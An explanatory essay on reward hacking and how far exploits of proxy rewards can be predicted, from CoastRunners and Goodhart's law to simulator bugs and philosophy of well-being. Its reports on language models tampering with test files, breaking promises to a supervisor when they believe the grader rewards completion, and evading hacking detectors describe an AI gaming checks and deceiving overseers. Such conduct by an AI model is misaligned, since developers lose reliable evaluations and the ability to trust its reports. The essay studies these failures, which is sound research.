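# Which proxy states reward-maximising optimisers exploit, and how far this can be predicted

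## What a proxy reward is and what it means to exploit one

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning system a high score without giving its designers what they wanted. It occurs mostly in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by letting it try things, scoring each attempt, and adjusting it to score higher later. Engineers have seen it in simulated robots, in programs that play video games and, more recently, in language models that write software. Reward hacking is well established, but it is much less clear how far anyone can predict which high-scoring shortcut a given system will take.

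### How a reward changes a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, and an environment responds to each action with a number called a reward. The agent's way of choosing its actions is its policy. For a program that plays a video game, the actions are button presses and the reward may be the points on the screen. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) applies this framework to language models, where the model is the agent, its answer is the action, and the environment returns a reward for the answer.

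In training, the policy repeatedly produces an output, a scorer gives it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the choices behind a high number more probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model needs no extra machinery for this, because it already assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text and training only has to shift those probabilities. The reward typically arrives once, at the end, so the algorithm has to use a single number to credit or blame every small choice in a long answer. The policy gets no information about what earned the score.

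The number also has to be something a computer can produce easily and very often. Designers can seldom measure what they want in that way, so they use a stand-in, or proxy. A company that wants helpful conversation can use user ratings, and one that wants working code can use unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives both as examples of proxies. Someone who wants a program to play a game well can use the game's score. People choose these numbers because they usually rise when the desired outcome improves, but each can also rise without any improvement. A user may rate a flattering answer highly, code can pass ten tests and fail on an eleventh input, and some games give points for things that have little to do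 with winning.

Training on human preferences still involves a proxy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual procedure in three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a second network, called a reward model, to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert describes reward models as proxies of the true objective. The language model learns to satisfy the reward model's imitation of people's judgement rather than the judgement itself.

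The *true objective* is the outcome the designers want, which the training process cannot measure directly. The *proxy reward* is the measurable score that training maximises in its place. *Reward hacking* is gaining proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* gives a formal definition. An *exploit* is a particular way to hack the reward, such as repeating a bonus in a game or printing a string that an automatic marker accepts. *Optimisation pressure* is how far training or selection has moved the policy towards higher proxy reward. Many thousands of training updates exert much more of it than a few do, and picking the best-scoring of a thousand sampled answers exerts some without any training.

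Reinforcement learning is the usual setting for proxy exploitation, but not the only one. Rogero cites a network that learned from labelled X-rays to detect pneumonia, partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan. Hospitals differed in how many pneumonia patients they had, so this method worked on the training scans but failed on unfamiliar ones.

### Goodhart's law

The general idea is older than any of these systems. In the early 1970s, central banks began using monetary targets to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed a law to describe this at a conference in Sydney that year: "any observed statistical regularity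 will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

*Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of Goodhart's own account, describes his remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Selection alone could explain some of the pattern, since the measure that has looked most stable has probably been lucky, and its apparent stability has the most room to decline. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that the regularities can be real and still depend on the institutions in place during data collection. Similarly, passing unit tests is good evidence of working code as long as whoever writes the code is trying to solve the problem.

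The best-known version of Goodhart's law is Marilyn Strathern's later, broader restatement in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 anthropological paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Both versions of Goodhart's law predict that a measure will fail, but not where. A central banker who had accepted the law in 1970 would have expected the chosen measure to drift away from income, but could not have used the law to predict which other kinds of money people would move into, or how soon. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later separated four mechanisms behind such failures, which is a step towards predicting where they will occur.

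Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts lists of numbers. The proxy reward is the number of unit tests the function passes, out of ten. The true value is the share of users' lists that it will sort correctly.

| What the policy submits | Proxy reward (tests passed) | True value (users' lists sorted) |
|---|---|---|
| An empty function | 0 | 0% |
| A function that copes only with short lists | 6 | 60% |
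| A correct but slow function that runs out of time on one test | 9 | 98% |
| A lookup table holding the ten expected answers | 10 | under 1% |

Maximising the proxy selects the lookup table, although the slow function has the highest true value. The proxy and the true value rise together up to nine tests passed, so optimising the proxy is harmful only when it goes on to gain the last point.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric explanation of the same pattern. It represents every possible policy as a point in a bounded region and each reward as a direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which may also raise the true reward, until the policy reaches the boundary and has to turn along it. If the angle between the two rewards is above a critical threshold, moving along the boundary lowers the true reward. More optimisation pressure makes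 this more likely, but it does not happen if the angle is small enough.

If the table had a fifth row for a function that is both correct and fast, that function would also pass all ten tests. It would earn the same proxy reward as the lookup table, so which of the two a system ends up with would depend on something the table doesn't include.

### Four things one might predict

"Prediction" can mean at least four things here, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

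A forecaster can ask four questions about exploits. The first is whether one *exists*, meaning that some available state has more proxy reward and less true value than an honest attempt. A careful reader of the ten tests could answer this for the lookup table without training anything. The second is *which* exploit the system will find. Real coding tasks offer several, since a policy might also edit the test file or mark the difficult test as one to skip, so the forecaster has to rank them. The third is *when* the exploit will become common during training, which matters to a developer who could stop earlier. The fourth is how much *damage* the exploit does to the true objective. The lookup table ruins the product, whereas a habit of ending every answer with a compliment might do very little harm.

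The existence of an exploit is the easiest of these to establish, but it doesn't show that a model will learn to use the exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems deliberately built with 26 types of exploit. The researchers still found it harder than they expected to get models to hack these problems through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3, the model family they were using, tends not to generalise hacking from one coding problem to the next. When they trained models on written examples instead, the GPT-OSS family generalised hacking much more readily than Qwen 3, even though the loopholes were the same.

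We therefore distinguish an ideal maximiser from a learner. An ideal maximiser knows the proxy reward of every state and picks the state with the highest, so the table alone is enough to predict its choice. A learner earns reward only for what it tries. If it writes a slow, correct function in one attempt out of five and a lookup table in one out of ten thousand, training will reinforce the slow function for a long time before the learner is likely to try the lookup table. To predict a learner, we need both the table and a rough idea of how often the learner produces each row.

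The gap between an exploit existing and a system finding it has probably shrunk. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which found exploits mostly through random exploration, with recent language models, which often reason about how they will be evaluated and act on that reasoning. A system that can work out from a task description what the scorer will accept does not need to find it by chance. Such a system does not necessarily hack at every opportunity. Rogero finds that exploits become more sophisticated as models become more capable, but that results are mixed on whether they become more frequent.

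### Whether the policy pursues the reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training on reward does not, in general, produce a system whose goal is reward, although the word "maximiser" can suggest that it does. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it has received. In these methods, Turner argues, reward only makes the computations that led to it more likely to run again. For example, when someone eats pizza with friends, the taste releases reward in the brain. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see everyone. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already present and helped to bring the reward about.

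The same goes for a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens its routines for spotting and grabbing rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but its training so far has not strengthened any plan to seize it. Turner's test for a "reward optimizer" is whether the agent reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward.

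Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. Selection for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, a policy that heads for red things scores as well as one that aims at reward itself. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm reaches the reward-maximising policy, but they assume exploration thorough enough to force a learner across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, and real learners do not explore that thoroughly.

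Turner's argument does not make exploits less likely. Hard-coded answers earn reward, so training strengthens the habit of writing them whether or not the policy represents reward. But it does mean that one can't forecast exploits simply by asking what an agent that wanted reward would do. The argument is weakest for language models, whose pretraining Turner says the essay had not analysed. Pretraining includes text about rewards and graders, so these models start reinforcement learning with thoughts about reward that, by Turner's own mechanism, training can strengthen. Turner also grants that some people seem to care about reward for its own sake.

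*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), a joint project of the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports an experiment on whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever automatic process scores the model's outputs, and the paper's term for this dependence is reward-seeking. Ordinary observation cannot reveal reward-seeking as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers then do the same things.

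So the researchers changed the beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of fictitious articles, memos and style guides about a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and some other party prefers the opposite. In one such world the grader likes Python's compact list comprehensions and users like explicit loops. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both the same coding tasks. For a feature *f*, the measure is

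grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the other party does not − rate of *f* when the other party prefers *f* and the grader does not.

The researchers added the opposing party because an earlier version without one had failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must favour them too.

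They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. Gaps between the other parties (users, leadership and an invented European regulation) changed comparatively little, which suggests the change was specific to the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

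The clearest difference was in a test of honesty, where the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool but can finish the task only by breaking that promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents swapped what the two wanted. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The absolute rates are less reliable than the gaps because both sets of documents pushed the early checkpoint well below its usual rate of promise-breaking, perhaps by making honesty more salient.

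Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the mean gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The fictitious documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so at least the reward-hacking gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general than that behaviour. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that a model can instead hack from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward at all, and that a reward-seeker can behave well.

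This evidence weakens Turner's central claim but does not refute it. The definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other aim, so the experiment cannot show that reward has become a model's final goal. Yet the 9% figure comes close to Turner's own test. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly kept its promise, even though this meant not finishing a task it would otherwise have finished. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and a model with safety training might behave differently.

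If the result holds more widely, predicting exploits will require knowing what a model thinks its grader accepts, as well as which exploits have worked before. A policy that tracks its grader will switch exploits as soon as its beliefs about the grader change, whereas a policy that only repeats what has worked will keep using its old one. A model can form these beliefs from very little evidence. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model returns 4.

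## A racing boat that scored points without finishing, and other simulated agents

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but they score points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when researchers used this score as the reward for a reinforcement-learning agent, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race.

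The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets again and again, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than human players' and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

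### Working out the loop in advance

Before training any agent, a designer could work out that something like this might happen. Suppose that finishing a race earns 50 points and ends the episode (one run of the game), while a 10-step loop earns 3 points and can be repeated for as long as the episode lasts. Looping earns 0.3 points per step, so it overtakes the 50 points for finishing after about 167 steps. In an episode of 100 steps, a boat that only loops earns 30 points, fewer than one that heads straight for the finish. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the looping boat earns 300. An ideal maximiser would do better than either by looping until time had almost run out and then crossing the line.

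Many training algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. An endless loop is then worth 0.3 / (1 − γ) points. If γ were above 0.994, even a boat that could finish on its next move would do better to loop. At 0.99, the loop is worth only 30 points, so finishing is better. A designer could therefore create or remove the exploit by changing γ, without changing the points.

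This calculation uses the reward rule and one fact about the game, which is that the targets come back. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, argues that one cannot analyse the reward without the environment. It suggests that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had no lagoon or its targets stood elsewhere. That is right, but anyone who had played CoastRunners for a few minutes could have noticed that the targets return and predicted that a looping exploit might exist. To predict the lagoon in particular, a forecaster would also have needed a map of the targets and the time each took to reappear, to compare the points per second of different circuits.

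The loop was also easy for a learner to find. A boat that hits a target by accident scores at once and can then improve its circle a little at a time, whereas finishing the race takes a long sequence of good moves. OpenAI suggests in its post that very little human feedback might have stopped the circling. That seems plausible because a burning boat is easy to notice, but in a later experiment a robot claw learned to fool its human rater.

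### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping is useful because an agent rewarded only for finishing may never finish by chance. However, the agent can end up earning more from the extra rewards than from reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer first assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state *s*. For a move from state *s* to state *s*′, the bonus is then

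*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is the change in potential. The bonuses along any route add up to the potential at its end minus the potential at its start, so a route that returns to its starting state earns no total bonus. For the boat, Φ could be the distance covered along the course. Moving forward would earn points, moving back would lose the same number, and a lap of the lagoon would earn nothing.

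With discounting, the bonuses no longer cancel exactly around a loop, but their discounted total still depends only on the route's two ends. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the bonuses change every policy's total reward from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(start), so they cannot change which policy is best. Klassen (2016) points out in a lecture on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal, because the same argument applies to every policy.

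In Klassen's example, a bicycle moves along a row of four states towards a goal beyond the last one. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. With no time limit, the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move back, going forward and back loses 2 points, the same as without the bonus.

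This mistake has occurred in practice. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point. Dharna and colleagues report a similar case from the game StarCraft II, where researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that grew back, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of killing the enemies.

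All these agents exploited a cycle with positive net reward, meaning they could return to the same state with more points than before. Rewarding changes in a potential cannot create such a cycle, because the potential has the same value each time the agent returns to a state. A designer can look for positive cycles before training by checking which rewarded events can happen more than once and how much reward the agent loses by resetting them. A program can search exhaustively for such cycles in a small simulator, but a large game has far too many states.

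A positive cycle is only a warning sign, because repeating it may be intended or may not be optimal. A robot that sorts parcels all day should repeat a rewarded cycle. In the boat example, finishing straight away earns more reward than looping if the episode is short. The proof by Ng and colleagues is consistent with this, since it shows only that a bonus that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

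The guarantee also covers only the bonuses, so if the underlying reward is a poor proxy, it remains one. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the method to arbitrary bonuses, such as those that encourage exploration, and proves that an agent cannot hack them once it has reached an optimal policy, but this guarantee does not cover an agent that is still learning.

### Nine flawed proxies in four simulators

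Checking for cycles finds only exploits that repeat. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied a wider range of flaws. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulators, trained agents on each proxy, and scored the agents on a true reward they never received.

In the traffic simulator, the policy controls a few self-driving cars among others that imitate human drivers, either where a slip road joins a motorway or where a motorway narrows. In the COVID simulator, which uses population data from Austin, Texas, the policy raises, lowers or maintains the level of social-distancing rules each day. In the third simulator, the policy gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, with a new dose every five minutes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

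Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws into three types:

- *Misweighting*: the proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalising sharp acceleration too little.
- *Ontological error*: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- *Scope error*: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or period, such as speed on motorways but not on local streets.

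| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
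| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the only scope error. Leaving out or replacing a quantity may therefore be more dangerous than weighting it badly, but nine cases are too few to establish a rule. Knowing the type of error also doesn't help much in predicting what an agent will do.

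Predicting which state an optimiser will exploit requires looking at the particular proxy. In the merging task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to join the motorway, slowing the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road. Suppose that 20 cars are travelling on the motorway at 30 metres per second, and that a merging car would bring all 21 cars to 28. If it stops instead, the average is 600 / 21, or about 28.6. The proxy is therefore higher when the merging car stops, although its passengers' commuting time grows without limit. A person could have found this exploit by hand, because an average over cars gives little weight to a single stationary one.

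### What happened as agents became more capable

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In the cases where the true reward fell, larger networks typically earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the traffic policy could control acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell. More COVID testing, which gave the policy better information, also slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though the table lists this proxy as harmless.

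In four of the five harmful cases the fall was sudden. The agents behaved acceptably below a certain network size and qualitatively differently above it, as when the cars stopped merging. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions and conclude that extrapolating from a visible trend will not catch every exploit. A developer who had tested only small networks in the traffic simulation would have seen the cars merge, with little warning that they would stop merging under larger networks. The pencil calculation predicts that the exploit exists, but not the network size at which it appears.

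Pan and colleagues found hacking even where the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, so a close correlation does not reliably protect a designer. Of their proxies, only speed in the merging task had a negative correlation with the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) nevertheless reports that higher average speed goes with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving. The two results are compatible because the correlation depends on who is driving. Human drivers rarely park on a slip road to keep other traffic moving, so data on their driving include almost no examples of what happens when someone does.

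*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as a case where a proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but a policy optimised for the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) extend this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by training a policy to do well under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. The correlation does not limit how low the true reward could be in states the reference policy never visits, so exploits there cannot be detected from the correlation alone.

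### Whose objective counts as the true one

Some failures that Pan and colleagues describe are less clear-cut than the stopped cars. In the COVID simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes a political penalty for imposing restrictions before people can see the danger. Someone who didn't share that concern might prefer the larger networks' policy.

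The glucose case is even more doubtful. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. With an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, their treatment cost more in total, and the study uses cost as the true reward, from the standpoint of a poorer patient. Liu and colleagues use the same simulator but reverse the roles, with the patient's expected cost as the proxy and a measure of blood glucose as the true reward. A safer but more expensive treatment is therefore a failure under the first study's true reward but a success under the second's.

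### Attempts to detect and repair the damage

If exploits can appear suddenly, developers may want a way to detect them, so Pan and colleagues set a detection task. A detector receives one trusted policy of moderate quality and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. Their detectors compare how likely each policy is to take each action at successive moments of a run, and combine the differences into one score. The measure of success is the probability that a detector scores a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one, so guessing achieves 50%.

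Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Two detectors that averaged the differences over a run reached 88.9% on the narrowing motorway but only 45.2% and 59.5% on COVID. A detector that used the range of the differences instead reached 88.1% on COVID but 57.1% on the traffic proxy with a scope error. A developer would therefore have had to know which detector suited which exploit. The test was also small, with 10 to 23 policies per task, and a single author labelled them. Pan and colleagues add that a policy trained against a detector might learn to evade it.

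Later researchers used these simulators to test repairs. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) trained an agent on a flawed proxy and collected preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's. They then learned a correction to the reward, mainly by lowering it where the agent's behaviour lost the comparison, and repeated the process. This took substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, because correcting a few transitions between states can be enough. The method does not predict exploits, because it can correct one only after the agent has displayed it.

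Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace many cases of reward hacking to one of two misjudgements. Designers underestimate how small rewards add up, as in the boat race, or they fail to foresee which actions will earn the most, as when an agent exploits a bug. Designers can correct the first mistake with arithmetic. The second occurred in the Riverraid experiments, which rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Better agents generally flew further and scored more points, as the designers hoped. But some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, so they could survive for a long time without shooting.

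### Exploits that are not visible in the reward

Studying the reward cannot reveal an exploit that depends on an undocumented fact about the environment. Dharna and colleagues recount a clear example, in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The reward depended on whether the hiders stayed hidden. The original paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), notes that nothing in the reward directly encouraged the agents to touch the objects.

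After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from objects. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Eventually the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. The hiders learned that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall and out of the game. The reward was a fair description of hide-and-seek, and studying it would not have revealed either trick. To predict them, a forecaster would have needed to know how the simulator handled forces and collisions, and to imagine how agents could use its errors.

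The same bug can affect learners differently, as researchers at OpenAI found when they trained agents to play Minecraft. They rewarded an agent for obtaining useful items, such as a crafting table. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item appears in the inventory, but the player has not made it and cannot use it. The reward function counted this phantom item as a real one.

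According to Dharna and colleagues, an agent first trained to imitate a broad collection of human play exploited this bug, and so never made the real table it needed for a wooden pickaxe. Another agent, trained on only the first few minutes of human games, when people constantly make simple tools, did not exploit it. The researchers suspect this was because it had a stronger habit of crafting properly. Both agents had the same reward and faced the same bug, so a forecaster with a complete list of Minecraft's bugs would still have needed to know how each agent tended to behave before training on the reward began.

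The last case comes from NetHack, a text-based dungeon game. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and most earlier methods had failed. A system called Motif added a second reward, based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress, and passed the success check in 40% of attempts. The check tested only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, and the agent passed it without going down to the Oracle. It stayed on the first level until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. This made it hallucinate, so that nearby monsters changed appearance at random, and eventually one of them looked like the Oracle.

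*Motif* (2023), the original paper, calls this "misalignment by composition", because the language model's reward matched human intuition until the researchers combined it with the reward for the task. Inspecting the added reward by itself would not have revealed the exploit. Studying earlier agents would not have revealed it either, because none had found the trick. The researchers suspect that those agents explored too little to find it. But hallucination is a standard part of NetHack, so an experienced player who had read the code for the success check could have predicted the exploit before training began.

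## Feeling satisfied and getting what one wants: two thought experiments and a brain experiment

The NetHack agent passed its check by meeting a monster that only looked like the Oracle. People can be similarly mistaken about their own lives. A novelist might die content, believing that many people had read her last book when almost no one had. Another might die disappointed, a week before his book began to sell. Philosophers of well-being, who study what is ultimately good for a person, disagree about which life went better.

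The contented novelist has *felt satisfaction*, the experience of having got what one wanted. The disappointed novelist has *desire fulfilment*. Heathwood (2016) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that this requires only that the desired thing actually happens. The person need not know about it or feel anything.

Whether feeling satisfied or getting what one wants matters for well-being depends on the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out three standard kinds. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people, and not only because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires.

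Economists have long used desires as a stand-in for satisfaction. Heathwood describes how A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, took welfare to consist of states of consciousness but wanted something measurable. Pigou settled on money, which measures those states only indirectly, through what people want enough to pay for. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and defined welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which had begun as a proxy for it.

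Desire fulfilment can also be very remote from a person's life. In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), you meet a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly want them to recover. You never meet again, and the stranger recovers without your knowledge. An unrestricted desire theory implies that this made your life go better, which Parfit found implausible. Heathwood suggests counting only the fulfilments that a person is aware of. But then a partner's secret affair does no harm to someone who never finds out, however much they wanted a faithful partner. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, treats whether to require awareness as one of the most important choices a desire theorist has to make.

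### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank, connected to the machine, might have the experience of writing a great novel. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely to have the experience of doing so.

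The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* compares this version with a later one from Nozick's *The Examined Life* (1989). People plug in for two years at a time in the 1974 version, but for life in the 1989 version, and they forget having done so. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines and offer them to everyone, so nobody has to stay behind to help other people. These stipulations remove practical reasons for refusing, which leaves the question of whether anything matters to a person besides how their life feels from the inside.

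A hedonist seems committed to saying that life in the machine is better if it contains more pleasure. Most people disagree, and many philosophers took this as a refutation of hedonism. But even if most people value contact with reality, it does not follow that it is good for them. The argument is more convincing as an inference to the best explanation, namely that so many people value contact with reality because it is part of a good life. That inference is weaker if something else explains their answers.

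Most people surveyed refuse the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 84% of participants rejected the 1974 version in a study by Dan Weijers (2014), and 71% rejected a shorter version in a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018). Some did not accept the terms of the thought experiment. In Weijers's study, 34% of those who refused ignored a stipulation, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers thought another 10% had imagined features the story does not contain, such as a frightening machine. Philosophers may do no better, since Guido Löhr (2018) found such failures in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

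These mistakes probably do not explain why the majority refuse. Of every 100 people in Weijers's study, 84 would refuse and 16 would accept. Discarding 44% of the refusals and none of the acceptances leaves 47 refusals and 16 acceptances, so about three quarters of the remaining people would still refuse.

Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever situation one is already in, is a bigger problem. Everyone who answers Nozick's question believes that they live in reality, so preferring reality and preferring no change lead to the same answer. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard separated the two by asking people to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. Roughly half chose to stay, and a large majority did when told that their real life was in prison.

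De Brigard's result suggests that people care both about reality and about keeping what they have. If they cared about only one of these, nearly all of them should have made the same choice. The result weakens the argument against hedonism but does not show that hedonism is right, because about half of the participants were willing to leave a familiar life for a real one that promised no more pleasure. Those who stayed may not have been hedonists either, since they may have cared about the people they believed they knew rather than about pleasure.

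Hedonists can also accept that people have this intuition but explain it away, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their strongest reply. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, because they cannot become absorbed in a book or a game. So people benefit from believing that reading, friendship and achievement are good in themselves, even if only the pleasure they bring is. That may be true, but a similar argument could explain away almost any belief about what is good for us.

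### Whether desire theories escape the machine

Desire theorists usually think the experience machine supports their view. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not merely want the experience of writing one, so the machine leaves the desire unfulfilled. But a minority of people want to plug in, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard desire theory implies life in the machine would be better for them. This conflicts with the majority's view that such a life is not a good one.

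Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the experience machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is one for desire theories too. They raise an objection much like the usual one to hedonism, and also ask whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. This question is a difficulty for desire theories because the machine can fulfil every desire that concerns only experiences. A person who could learn to want the feeling of friendship instead of friends would have far more fulfilled desires inside the machine than outside it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the conventional view that the machine refutes hedonism but not desire theories.

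### The desire machine

Changing people's desires can cause trouble even without a simulation. *The desire machine* (Forrester, 2024, *Analysis*) describes a machine that performs minor neurosurgery on people so that they want everything that actually happens. They return to their ordinary lives free of frustration and pleased by everything they experience, but they have no motive to change anything and sink into lethargy.

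These people are not deceived, and their desires are fulfilled, because they want the world to be as it is. Hedonism and a simple desire theory therefore both imply that entering the machine would be good for them, but Forrester thinks it obviously would not be.

The underlying problem is how to judge a change of desire. One option is to use the desires the person has beforehand, but by that standard almost every change is bad. Someone who wants coffee in the morning will be less likely to get it after losing the desire, because they will no longer try, so their present desire counts against the change. By the same standard, adults were wrong to give up what they wanted as children.

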